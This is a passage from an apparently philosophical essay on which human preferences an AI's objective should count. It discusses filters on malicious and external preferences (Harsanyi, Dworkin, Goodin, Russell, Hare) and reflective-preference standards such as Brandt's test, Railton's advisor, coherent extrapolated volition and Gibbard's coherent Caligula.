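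Each person's preferences get a positive weight, and the weights are equal if the AI must also treat people alike. Russell notes that the result holds when people agree about how likely different futures are. He and two colleagues found in 2018 that when people disagree, the weights should shift towards those whose predictions come true.

These assumptions allow preferences for anything, including the suffering of others. A spectator's utility includes his pleasure at the victim's pain, and with equal weights the total again changes by n − 100. Giving each spectator half the victim's weight only raises the number of spectators needed for the total to increase from 101 to 201. The lower weight also halves the value that the AI places on their food, health and safety, because each person has a single weight for everything they want. To exclude a spectator's cruelty but still count his health,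 designers have to alter his utility function before they add it to the others.

### Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill

Harsanyi makes this alteration himself. In the same essay, Harsanyi excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the total, and his argument has two premises:

1. We have moral duties to satisfy other people's preferences because of a general goodwill towards them.
2. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of malice.

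He concludes that malicious preferences should not count. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". The AI would therefore ignore a spectator's pleasure in another person's pain but give full weight to the spectator's other preferences.

Harsanyi's conclusion is stronger than his premises. Goodwill towards the spectator might give us some reason to please him, though our goodwill towards the victim would normally outweigh it. The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart took roughly this view. He held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels us because sadists do harm. To reach his conclusion, Harsanyi has to assume that goodwill gives us no reason at all to satisfy malice. Many people would accept that assumption, but it is a further moral judgment.

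Another of Harsanyi's arguments for utilitarianism supports counting malicious preferences. He asks which society a self-interested person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. With one victim and 200 spectators, the chooser has a 1 in 201 chance of losing 100 and a 200 in 201 chance of gaining 1. They would accept the cruelty because their expected gain is about 0.5. Someone can therefore exclude malicious preferences if their reason for adding up preferences is goodwill, but not if their reason is this gamble.

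### Dworkin's appeal to equality

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to remove all external preferences, including kind ones. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, illustrates Dworkin's argument with a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference. He might also support it out of contempt for black people, which is an external preference.

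Dworkin thinks utilitarianism is attractive because it treats everyone's wishes as equally important. But if external preferences count, an applicant's prospects depend partly on how much other people like or respect her. People with no stake in the decision could keep her from getting a place just by despising her. Dworkin thinks this fails to treat her as an equal, so only personal preferences should count.

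Dworkin also called counting external preferences a form of "double counting". That description fits affection fairly well, since a child's recovery would count once for the child and again for each parent, but it doesn't fit the spectators, whose wish for food and wish for cruelty are two different preferences, each counted once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is undercounting, because it ignores some of what people want. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, and Dworkin later said he had meant it only as a summary of his argument.

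In a later version, Dworkin argued that a Nazi's wish for Jews to have less rests on a theory of justice that contradicts utilitarianism, so a utilitarian can't be neutral about that theory. But a utilitarian can consider a theory false and still count the wishes of people who believe it. The argument would also exclude wishes based on much more appealing theories, such as John Rawls's egalitarian theory, and it wouldn't exclude the wishes of a sadist who has no theory. Chang argues more simply that if the point of adding up preferences is to show equal concern for everyone, a preference that denies someone equal concern shouldn't be included.

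### Goodin's laundering and Russell's zero

Robert Goodin's *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, distinguishes output filters from input filters. An output filter rules out certain decisions whatever people want, as a constitutional right does. An input filter excludes certain preferences from consideration.

The difference matters even when nobody is asking for anything terrible. Suppose an office AI has to choose between two holiday rotas that are equally good, except that one makes an employee miss her sister's wedding, and her manager would enjoy making her miss it. An output filter against violence permits both rotas, so the AI might choose the crueller one if the manager's enjoyment was strong enough. An input filter would exclude that enjoyment. Goodin favours input filters because he thinks that officially counting a wish to humiliate someone disrespects that person,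 even if the wish doesn't affect the outcome.

He tries to justify laundering, his name for this filtering, without appealing to anything beyond people's preferences and the reasons for adding them up. He gives five grounds:

- People's choices can misrepresent their preferences, for example when they lack information.
- People may agree to stop meddling in each other's lives, each on condition that the others do the same.
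- A person may wish that they didn't have a certain preference.
- A person's preferences may imply another preference that they don't acknowledge.
- The reasons for adding up preferences may rule some of them out, as Harsanyi argues.

Goodin uses the fourth ground to argue that a sadist's preferences imply a wish for public policy to respect people's dignity, even if the sadist demands the opposite. A sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog because the man has a dignity that other people recognise. If policy treated the man like a dog, the sadist would lose this extra pleasure. But the argument works only for someone who wants to humiliate people, since a person who simply wants a rival to be in pain doesn't need anyone to respect the rival. Goodin accepts that grounds like these may not exclude every preference we would want to exclude, and that we may then have to fall back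 on ideals that don't come from people's preferences.

Russell has a simpler filter, which gives zero weight to sadism, pride and envy, though he gives no argument for it in his slides. In his formula for caring, envy and pride, this means setting any negative weight that a person puts on someone else's wellbeing to zero and leaving positive weights unchanged. The spectators' gains then disappear, and the cruelty lowers the total by 100 however many spectators there are.

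The AI has to give malice a weight of exactly zero. If it counted malice at 1% of its strength, it would still favor the cruelty when there were more than 10,000 spectators, a small audience for an online video. Chang makes the same point about discounting external preferences.

### Hare's case for counting everything

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that harmful preferences did not need to be filtered out. In his view, a desire counts in proportion to its strength, whatever it is for, provided that the person would still have it if they were perfectly prudent. He thought a sadist would almost never get his way, because the victim's suffering usually outweighs the sadist's pleasure, sadists can often find substitute pleasures or even be cured, and allowing cruelty has enormous side effects.

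Hare accepts that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied. He thinks it obvious that no real Nazi had a desire that strong, and he doesn't trust our horror at the imaginary case. Moral intuitions come from an upbringing that prepares people for situations they are likely to meet, so Hare thinks they are a poor guide to far-fetched ones.

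Harsanyi pointed out in a 1988 essay that the Nazis' desires don't have to be intense if there are enough Nazis for each victim. Hare replied that the necessary ratio would border on fantasy. Hare may be right about murder, but Chang raises more ordinary cases. Suppose a government is undecided about admitting a few hundred immigrants, and millions of citizens mildly dislike foreigners. None of these citizens is a fanatic, but counting their dislike could easily settle the decision.

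An AI could make Hare's prediction more or less accurate. It might give sadists a harmless substitute, such as violent fiction written to their taste. But it could also hide an act of cruelty so well that it had few side effects, or find an audience of millions for it.

Hare's theory also gives ordinary people a reason to obey simple rules such as "never torture anyone", since they lack the time, information and self-control to work out the exceptions correctly. An "archangel" who knew everything and had no bias could do without the rules and maximise total preference satisfaction. Designers who want an AI to work out what would best satisfy everyone's preferences are trying to build something close to this archangel, which would arrange the spectacle if the crowd were big enough. The designers could instead give the AI the simple rules in case it miscalculates, but it would then refuse to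 torture because of a rule and not because of anyone's preferences.

### What the filters keep and what they remove

The table compares how three of the filters would treat five preferences.

| Preference | Harsanyi's original filter | Dworkin's filter | Russell's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spectator wants a victim to suffer | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| A parent wants a child to do well | Keeps it | Removes it | Keeps it |
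| A victim wants an attacker to suffer because he deserves it | Probably removes it | Removes it | Probably removes it |
| A runner wants to beat her rivals | Keeps it, unless it is envy | Unclear | Removes it |
| A user wants an AI to run their life | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Dworkin's filter makes sense for an AI that serves everyone, even though leaving out what parents want for their children sounds heartless. The child's own interests still count as much as those of a child with no parents. Harsanyi came round to this view. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he insists that parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness rather than their own, yet he leaves all external preferences out of the social total. The same filter would ruin a personal assistant that served only the parent. If the parent asked it to find the child a good school, only the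 parent's own benefit would count as a reason to do so.

Counting kind preferences can also lead to unfair results. Suppose two patients need the last dose of a medicine, and each would gain 10 points from it. One has five friends who would each gain 1 point from her recovery, and the other has no friends. Russell's filter counts the friends' preferences, so the patient with friends gets the dose by 15 to 10. She would still get it if the other patient needed it more and stood to gain 14. Dworkin's filter excludes the friends' preferences, so the equal patients tie at 10 each, and the needier one wins by 14 to 10. This is the inequality Dworkin objected to, but caused by affection instead of contempt. An AI that allocated medicine by Russell's rule would systematically favour people with many friends.

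Dworkin's filter also removes people's preferences about their own lives when these depend on moral or political preferences, such as an ascetic's wish to consume little so that others can have more. Chang objects that a utilitarian social planner following this rule should adopt policies to make environmentalists recycle less, since their satisfaction in recycling wouldn't count as a benefit. Chang would keep people's moral views about how to live their own lives and remove only their wishes about how others should live.

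Retribution is a harder case. A woman may want the man who attacked her to go to prison both because she wants to be safe from him and because she thinks he deserves to suffer. Every filter counts her wish for safety. Her wish that he suffer is a preference about someone else's life, so Dworkin's filter removes it. Harsanyi's word "resentment" probably covers it too, and it puts a negative weight on the attacker's wellbeing, which Russell would set to zero. An AI with any of these filters would support punishment only for its benefits, such as deterrence. Many utilitarians would be content with that, but people who believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer would say that the designers had sided against them in an old dispute.

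The runner's case shows that a filter might remove much of ordinary ambition, because a medal is a positional good. If the AI ignores the runner's pride, it can count her health and her enjoyment of training but not the thing she trains for, whereas counting her pride would give it a reason to aim for her rivals' failure. Goodin suggests that people might agree to rule out preferences for status because pursuing it is self-defeating, as nobody gets ahead if everyone tries equally hard. Dworkin's answer is unclear. Chang notes that he never defined the "goods" that a personal preference can be about, and the runner's preference is personal if being first is one of them.

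A filter can also leave everyone less satisfied, as in Sen's 1970 example of a conflict between individual liberty and the Pareto principle. A prudish man would like nobody to read a certain novel, but he would rather read it himself than let a certain woman read it. She would like to read it, but she would enjoy it even more if he had to. If only their preferences about their own reading count, she should read the book and he shouldn't. Yet both would prefer that only he read it. Chang proposes letting people waive the protection a filter gives them. The man and woman could then agree that only he reads the book, while a victim who objects to being tortured would still be protected.

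Filters on malice don't exclude the preferences of people who are merely indifferent to suffering. Suppose 101 spectators love the noise and excitement of a dangerous show and don't care that a performer is in agony. Their preferences are personal, so all three filters keep them, and the total still favours the show by 101 to 100. Cases like this are one reason contractualists reject adding up preferences altogether.

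### Telling malice from a sense of justice

To apply a filter, the AI has to know why people want what they want. Suppose two women each offer £50 to have a thief fined £500, with the money going to the government. One wants to see him hurt, and the other thinks he deserves it. They behave identically. Dworkin's white applicant would also behave the same way with either of the two motives.

The AI could learn more by checking whether each woman would still pay if the thief turned out to be innocent, if somebody else had already punished him, or if the fine was far larger than the theft. Someone who cares about justice should lose interest in all three cases, but so might a careful sadist who dares to hurt only people whom others think deserve it. So these tests would catch some malice, but as with other motives, behaviour alone can't establish why she wants him punished.

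The AI could ask the women for their reasons, but the filter would give them an incentive to lie. Once people know that it excludes malice but allows appeals to justice, those who want to hurt a rival will say that he deserves it. A filter that excluded retribution as well would avoid this problem, but it would also ignore sincere beliefs about justice.

People also filter out some of their own preferences when they make decisions in public. Goodin cites a study of Thai villagers who voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because during the meetings they came to care more about the good of the community. Users talking privately to an AI have no audience, so they will probably express more malice than people would at a village meeting.

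Dworkin faced a similar problem with democracy, because votes don't show why people cast them. He proposed giving people rights that prohibit the decisions external preferences are most likely to have produced. AI designers can do the same by forbidding an AI to torture anyone for any reason. This rule filters the AI's outputs, so the AI doesn't have to judge anybody's motives. It wouldn't have helped the employee who missed her sister's wedding, but it is much easier to apply to serious harm.

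### Whether a filter smuggles in a moral judgment

Part of the appeal of having an AI satisfy human preferences was that designers wouldn't have to choose a moral theory. A designer who excludes malicious preferences makes a moral choice that nobody's preferences required. This raises the question of why designers who may overrule a sadist shouldn't also overrule people whose religion or politics they dislike.

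One reply is that the objective contained moral judgments before anyone added a filter. Harsanyi's theorem gives people equal weights only if we assume that the AI should treat them alike, and a committed racist would reject that assumption. Someone also has to decide whose preferences count. An unfiltered total is therefore not neutral, though this doesn't show that any particular filter is right.

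Harsanyi, Dworkin and Chang argue that the values that make adding up preferences attractive, goodwill and equal concern, also justify filtering out harmful preferences. Their arguments have force for people who share those values, but the two values support different filters. Goodwill justifies excluding only malicious preferences, while equal concern also justifies excluding favouritism. Someone has to choose between these filters, and when only one dose of a medicine is left, that choice determines who gets it.

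Putting the filter to a vote would not spare designers from choosing, because they would still have to decide which preferences the vote counts. A wish about whose preferences should count is itself an external preference, so Dworkin's filter would exclude those votes. If the vote counted every preference, a hateful majority could vote to keep its hatred in the objective.

The worry about religion and politics is partly about how much discretion designers have. Russell's rule leaves them fairly little, because they only have to ask whether a person gives someone else's wellbeing a negative weight. Dworkin's rule covers kind and cruel preferences alike, so designers don't have to decide which are which. A rule against "objectionable" preferences would leave them far more discretion. In his essay, Harsanyi admits that he has no general test for which interests are legitimate, and says that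 finding one would be a major step forward for utilitarianism.

The objection refutes the claim that an AI can rule out cruelty simply by satisfying preferences. But it is a poor reason to do without a filter, because counting the spectators' pleasure is also a moral choice, which most people would find much harder to defend than excluding it.

### Why these filters don't reach dependence

The wish to have an AI run one's life is a personal preference, so a filter on external preferences does not remove it. Dworkin's filter can even increase its influence. Suppose a woman prefers having an AI run her life to making her own decisions by 8 points, while each of her four relatives wants her to regain her independence, for her own sake, by 3 points. Russell's filter keeps the relatives' preferences, which total 12 points and outweigh her 8, so the AI should hand her decisions back. Dworkin's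 filter removes the relatives' preferences, so the AI continues to run her life.

Russell's filter protects her only because she has relatives who worry about her. People who depend heavily on an AI may have nobody who worries about them, as seemed true of some users in Sharma and colleagues' study.

Designers could also filter out personal preferences that harm the person who holds them. But goodwill and equal concern don't justify this as they justify ignoring malice, because the dependent user isn't trying to hurt anyone or deny anyone equal treatment. Goodin's grounds for laundering preferences do extend to personal ones, so the AI could discount a user's wish to depend on it if the user would rather not have that wish. This wouldn't apply to a user who is content to be dependent.

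Harsanyi handles the similar problem of drug addiction without a filter, by asking what the addict would choose after considering the relevant facts carefully. If the addict would still choose the drug, Harsanyi accepts that choice. He also thinks we may refuse to help people act against their own interests, such as by not buying an alcoholic another drink, even when we have no right to stop them. An AI could likewise decline to take over any more of a user's decisions without forcing the user to do anything. But Harsanyi defines people's interests by their informed preferences, so his view would allow the AI to refuse only if the user, knowing all the relevant facts, would want to keep making those decisions.

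## What people would prefer on reflection

Several thinkers, including Harsanyi, hold that a person's good depends on what they would prefer on reflection, not what they actually prefer. For example, someone may want a strong drug only because they don't know its long-term effects, and giving it to them would satisfy their preference without doing them any good. These thinkers disagree about what the reflection should involve.

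### Brandt's test for desires

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational. The person repeatedly calls relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy", although it needs no therapist. He treated a desire as rational if and only if the person would still have it afterward (Loeb 1995).

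Suppose a woman avoids all dogs because one bit her when she was four. Whenever a friend invites her over, she pictures the friend's old labrador and reminds herself that it has never hurt anyone. Her aversion to the labrador is irrational by Brandt's standard if enough repetitions would make it fade, and rational if it would never fade.

The process covers all information that is available and relevant, as Brandt defines those terms (see Velleman 1988). Available information is roughly what the science of the person's time accepts, plus what public evidence supports, so the person doesn't have to become omniscient. The process changes only the strength of their desires. Nobody advises them what to want, and any desire that remains once they have taken in the facts passes the test, whatever it is for.

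### Railton's advisor

In a passage that Loeb quotes, Peter Railton defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends. On this account, the informed version of a person advises the actual one.

Railton needs the advisor because full information changes what it makes sense for someone to want. A lost tourist should want a map, but a fully informed version of him knows every street and doesn't need one. If the lost tourist copied the informed tourist's desires, he would stay lost. The informed tourist would therefore want his lost self to want a map.

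### Coherent extrapolated volition

Brandt and Railton were trying to explain what is rational or good for a person. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, instead proposed a goal for an AI far more capable than people. In his opening example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but that his "volition" is for box B. The AI would work out humanity's volition by predicting what people would want if four things about them changed.

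- **They knew more:** Fred would know where the diamond was.
- **They thought faster:** This also covers thinking better, so that people would notice simpler ways of getting what they want.
- **They were more the people they wished they were:** The AI would extrapolate a calmer version of someone who wishes they were less irritable.
- **They had grown up further together:** The AI would predict how people would influence each other, because people don't develop their values alone.

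The AI would then act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky would weigh wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could block a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose that people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody today can understand. The AI shouldn't encourage everyone to eat cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecake.

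The AI uses three measures to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they were given one and complain if they weren't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the problem and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

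Yudkowsky presents all this as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace. He had second thoughts about the rules for agreement before he finished the essay, because a system that always required compromise could make the programmers' first choices very hard to undo.

### A week in the mountains

The three standards can conflict even over an ordinary holiday. Daniel has a free week and wants to walk a high mountain route alone. He reads maps badly when tired, and the route passes the nests of a rare eagle, which walkers sometimes disturb.

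Under Brandt's test, Daniel repeatedly pictures the cold, the map-reading and the frightened birds. If he still wants to go alone as strongly as before, he should. Railton would consult an informed Daniel, who knows every path and could walk the route safely himself. But this Daniel is advising a man who will be tired and lost by the third day, so he would want that man to join a guided group. If people who had learned more and grown up further together would agree strongly that nobody should disturb the eagles while they nest, an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would keep all walkers off the route that month.

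| Standard | What changes | Whose wishes decide | Daniel's week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt's test | The strength of Daniel's desires, after repeated exposure to the facts | Daniel's | He walks alone |
| Railton's advisor | Daniel's information and reasoning, though he advises his actual self | The informed Daniel's, on behalf of the actual one | He joins a guided group |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone's knowledge, thinking, character and shared history | Humanity's, where people agree | He goes somewhere else |

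The answers could agree if the facts were different. If picturing a fall put Daniel off, Brandt's test would also favour the guided group, and if people's extrapolated wishes about the route conflicted, Yudkowsky's AI would leave the choice to Daniel. But telling an AI to satisfy "informed preferences" doesn't specify what Daniel should do.

### Whether anyone could compare whole lives

Russell describes preferences as rankings of complete futures, so a fully informed person would have to compare whole lives. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this ideal a "birds-eye point of view", from which people would know everything about the lives open to them, including what each would be like to live. She and the philosopher David Sobel doubt that one person could take in and compare all these lives.

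To know what a life is like, a person may need to have a particular character and even to be ignorant of certain things. A fisherman who has never left his island, for example, might love it partly because he has known nothing else. An observer who shared his ignorance couldn't compare his life with a surgeon's, and one who remembered being a surgeon wouldn't see the island as he does. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel objects that full-information theories remove the limitations that shape people's capacity to value things as they do.

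A defender of these theories could have the observer live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recall them all at the end. The observer would then have the information but would still need tastes by which to weigh the memories, and different lives produce different tastes. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) describes someone who will regret their choice whether they marry or stay single. If they marry, they will develop perfectionist standards and prefer to be single, but if they stay single, their standards will be easier to meet and they will prefer to be married. They can know this in advance and still not know which preference to follow.

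According to Murphy, Rosati also argues that an idealised self's desires would lack authority over the actual person. Railton partly avoids this objection by treating the idealised self as an advisor, since people sensibly take advice from those who know more, and a patient can benefit from a doctor without resembling one. But patients can choose and question their doctors, while nobody can question a hypothetical self.

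These doubts matter less for small choices. A theory of what is good for someone doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify everyone as bald or not. An observer who couldn't rank the fisherman's life against the surgeon's would still know that toothache makes either life worse. An AI could use a full-information standard for many everyday decisions, but the standard probably wouldn't give it the complete ranking of futures that Russell describes.

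### How the facts are presented

Brandt's test requires an ideally vivid presentation of the facts, but Velleman suspects that the result depends on how they are presented. If one walker in a thousand dies on Daniel's route, he could read that figure, read that 999 in a thousand come back, or look at a photograph of rescuers carrying a stretcher. The photograph is the most vivid of these, but a photograph of the sunrise from the summit is just as vivid and accurate. He might still want to go after seeing one set of pictures but not after seeing another. Whoever picks the ideal set is deciding how strongly each fact should move him, which is close to deciding what he should want.

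Designers could avoid picking one presentation by counting only the desires people would keep under every reasonable presentation. But this would leave many choices unsettled, and somebody would still have to decide which presentations were reasonable.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that the process resembles conditioning more than deliberation. The woman who avoids dogs may lose her fear the way people get used to a noise, without weighing any reasons. On this view, Brandt can tell which desires are psychologically healthy but not which are rational.

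Repeated exposure could conceivably weaken almost any desire, so Brandt specified that a desire is irrational only to the extent that exposure "would actually diminish it". The book replies that "actually" adds nothing, because "would" already refers to an imaginary process. This seems to overlook the difference between what would happen and what someone can merely imagine happening. Sugar would dissolve in water and sand wouldn't, even if nobody ever tries it. But desires are harder to test than sugar, because hardly anyone will ever go through Brandt's process for all of theirs.

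### Whether there is a rational self underneath

Some economists use reflective preferences to deal with inconsistent choices. They try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, a method known as preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the method models a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's consistent preferences. They see no good reason to believe that people contain such an agent.

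One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference in wording seems a poor reason to value a mug at more than twice as much. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

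Economists can correct such answers mathematically by estimating how much more weight a person gives to losses than to equal gains, then recalculating the person's preferences as if the weights were the same. According to Infante and colleagues, supporters of this method suggest that a doctor could use it to correct an unconscious patient's earlier survey answers before choosing a treatment. An AI that satisfied reflective preferences would do something similar for its users. But the method treats the extra weight on losses as an error because the chosen theory of rationality doesn't allow it, and the patient may never have accepted that theory.

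Infante and colleagues then ask whether perfect reasoning would make someone's choices consistent. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but also complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he makes no mistake by following his inclination and taking whichever is more prominent. Removing every error from Joe's reasoning could therefore leave his choices as inconsistent as before. SuperReasoner could make his choices consistent by inventing a preference for cake or fruit, but it would not be one that Joe had all along.

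Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Their argument applies where people have no settled ranking that an error could distort. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. Joe's preferences might then fail a standard of consistency even if there is no consistent chooser inside him.

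This reply removes the odd psychology but may not give an AI an answer. Joe would be consistent whether he always took the cake or always took the fruit. Even if he ought to have a precise preference, that doesn't mean he ought to have one of these in particular. Until he makes up his mind, there may be no fact about which would serve him better by his own standards.

### Choosing between idealisations

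In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out his doubts about a view he had long been inclined to hold, that what people should value depends on what idealised versions of them would value. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but an insight afterwards. On the view Carlsmith doubts, she should value egoism if her idealised self has read the novel and altruism if it has not.

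Carlsmith considers several ways to settle which idealisation is the right one. One is to imagine the person with full information. This is less neutral than it looks, because someone who knows every fact still has to decide between conflicting values, and the order in which they learned the facts may affect what they decide. Also requiring empathy, calm or a vivid imagination narrows the possibilities, but only by favouring some values over others.

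Designers could instead let each person choose how to idealise their own preferences. This respects the person's own standards, but people may be as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to want. It also treats their present views about reflection as correct, even if they want to settle all their beliefs immediately.

Letting the idealised person choose the idealisation procedure is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. It also isn't enough that the person approves of the procedure afterwards, because anyone who could brainwash a man into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him grateful for it.

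Yudkowsky anticipates part of this problem. He wants people's wishes extrapolated as they would wish, and he expects the first version of the procedure to design a better one. But he recognises that the first version has to work well enough to do that, and that different starting points might lead to different endpoints, each acceptable by its own standards. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist absorbed by an abstract puzzle about a grid of cells. If a way of life can change people's concerns this much, the results of "growing up further together" will depend on the society in which the AI imagines people doing so.

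Reasonable procedures might still mostly agree. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealised version of himself would want to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks, so doing either would be a mistake for him whichever version he trusts. Such agreement could rule out many terrible futures, but it helps less with choices on which thoughtful people differ. Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as possible advisors and thinks the actual person must decide how far to defer to any of them, but an AI that acts on one idealisation makes that decision for its user.

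### What an AI would have to predict

To apply Brandt's test to Daniel's holiday, an AI would have to predict how strongly he would want to go alone after many vivid reminders, which he has never actually been given. For Railton's standard, it would have to predict what Daniel would want for his actual self if he knew more than any human could. Yudkowsky's proposal would require predictions about billions of people and how they would change each other's minds. He suggests that the AI might work from a complete readout of each person's brain or an approximate model of their mind, but he concedes that an exact prediction is probably out of reach.

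Small errors in predicting a person's reflection would accumulate. If reaching a conclusion takes 20 steps, and the AI has an independent 97% chance of predicting each step correctly, it has only about a 54% chance of predicting them all correctly.

A platform can check within seconds whether it correctly predicted a user's click, but it can't check a prediction about what the user's fully idealised self would want, because nobody ever becomes that self. The user may object to the prediction, but they might also object to a correct one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why to anyone with an ordinary brain. If an AI reported that a user's idealised self wanted something like this, the user couldn't tell whether the AI was right.

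Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should stop when the spread is too high would catch only errors that make its predictions vary. If the AI's model of people exaggerated how much they come to value comfort as they learn more, a thousand simulated courses of reflection would all drift too far towards comfort, and the shared error would look like agreement.

Designers can test short extrapolations of a person's preferences. They could have the AI predict what Daniel would choose after an afternoon with a mountain guide, then arrange the afternoon and check the prediction. A good record would justify trusting similar predictions, but not predictions about a mind unlike any that has existed. The AI also shouldn't give Daniel the information itself, because it could make its prediction come true by persuading him.

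Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to help a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. He doesn't think this precaution is enough for a very powerful AI, because someone could insist on a wish without understanding that it would kill them. But if an AI may overrule a user who has heard its reasons and still objects, the user loses the most direct way of showing it that its prediction of what they would want on reflection was wrong.

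## Whether reflection removes the preference for dependence or for others' suffering

Better information would remove some cruel wishes. A man who wants his brother to suffer for stealing their mother's ring may stop wanting it when he learns that she gave the ring away. But Brandt's test and Railton's advisor put no limit on what a person may want after learning the facts and reasoning well. Some people might still want others to suffer, or want an AI to run their lives.

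### Caligula without mistakes

The philosopher Allan Gibbard described the hardest case in *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999). His "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor, wants other people to suffer, and his wish doesn't depend on any mistake. He knows every fact, including what the pain is like for his victims. He reasons without error, and his aims don't conflict with each other.

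Caligula's desire to make people suffer passes Brandt's test, because vividly picturing his victims' agony only reminds him of what he likes about it. Railton's advisor would be a better-informed version of Caligula, who would tell him how to hurt people more effectively. Yudkowsky's proposal would probably stop him, but only because other people's extrapolated wishes would oppose his.

The philosopher Sharon Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics" in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). One would knowingly starve to death to have a slim figure. Another, invented by Derek Parfit, cares about pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday.

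Street thinks people misjudge these characters because they picture an ordinary human being with one strange desire added. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts her point that if Parfit's man gets his normal preferences back at midnight on Monday, his earlier selves are in conflict with his Tuesday self and may have to plot to make sure he goes through with the agony. A human Caligula would have a similar problem, because he would presumably also want friends, safety and admiration, and his cruelty would deprive him of all three. To make him coherent, we have to remove those wants or rank them far below cruelty, and he then begins to look less like a person than like a member of another species.

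Reflection might remove the preference for others' suffering in some real people, because most who enjoy cruelty also care about other things that conflict with it. But a man whose cruelty is losing him his friends can resolve the conflict by giving up either the cruelty or the friends.

### A verdict that holds only for him

Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. She is a constructivist who holds that what someone has reason to do depends on their own values. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) summarises her test, which is whether a supposed reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other judgments about reasons. Caligula's supposed reason to torture passes because none of his other judgments counts against it.

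Even if Caligula has reason to torture people, other people's values give them excellent reasons to lock him up, and they don't have to convince him first. According to a commenter on exapologist's blog (2013), Street seems to separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. We could then call the torture morally wrong and still accept that Caligula has reason, all things considered, to go ahead.

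Street holds that a claim about reasons is true if it follows from "the practical point of view". Schwartz and Velasco (2019) doubt that this definition works even in ordinary cases. They argue that the claim "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows neither from Ann's own point of view nor from that of agents in general. If they are right, constructivists need a better definition before they can say anything definite about Caligula.

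Street's reply may satisfy someone deciding whether to approve of Caligula. It is less useful to designers who have told an AI to satisfy its user's reflective preferences, because Caligula's AI would be following its instructions correctly when it tortured people. The designers can refuse to build such an AI, and on Street's view their own values give them every reason to refuse. But the AI's objective would then be what the designers want on reflection, and it would satisfy users' preferences only as far as the designers can accept.

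### Korsgaard's argument that he must value others

Followers of Kant think that Caligula has made a mistake after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their version of constructivism the most ambitious, because it derives moral obligations from rational agency itself, so that they bind every rational being whatever it happens to want. Gibbard invented his Caligula in response to the best-known recent argument of this kind, from Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*. Simplified, it has four steps:

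1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. Their reasons come from practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "teacher" or "friend".
3. They need some such identity because they are human, whatever their particular roles. Anyone who acts for reasons therefore has to value their own humanity.
4. Reasons are public, in the sense that people can share them. Valuing one's own humanity therefore commits one to valuing everyone else's.

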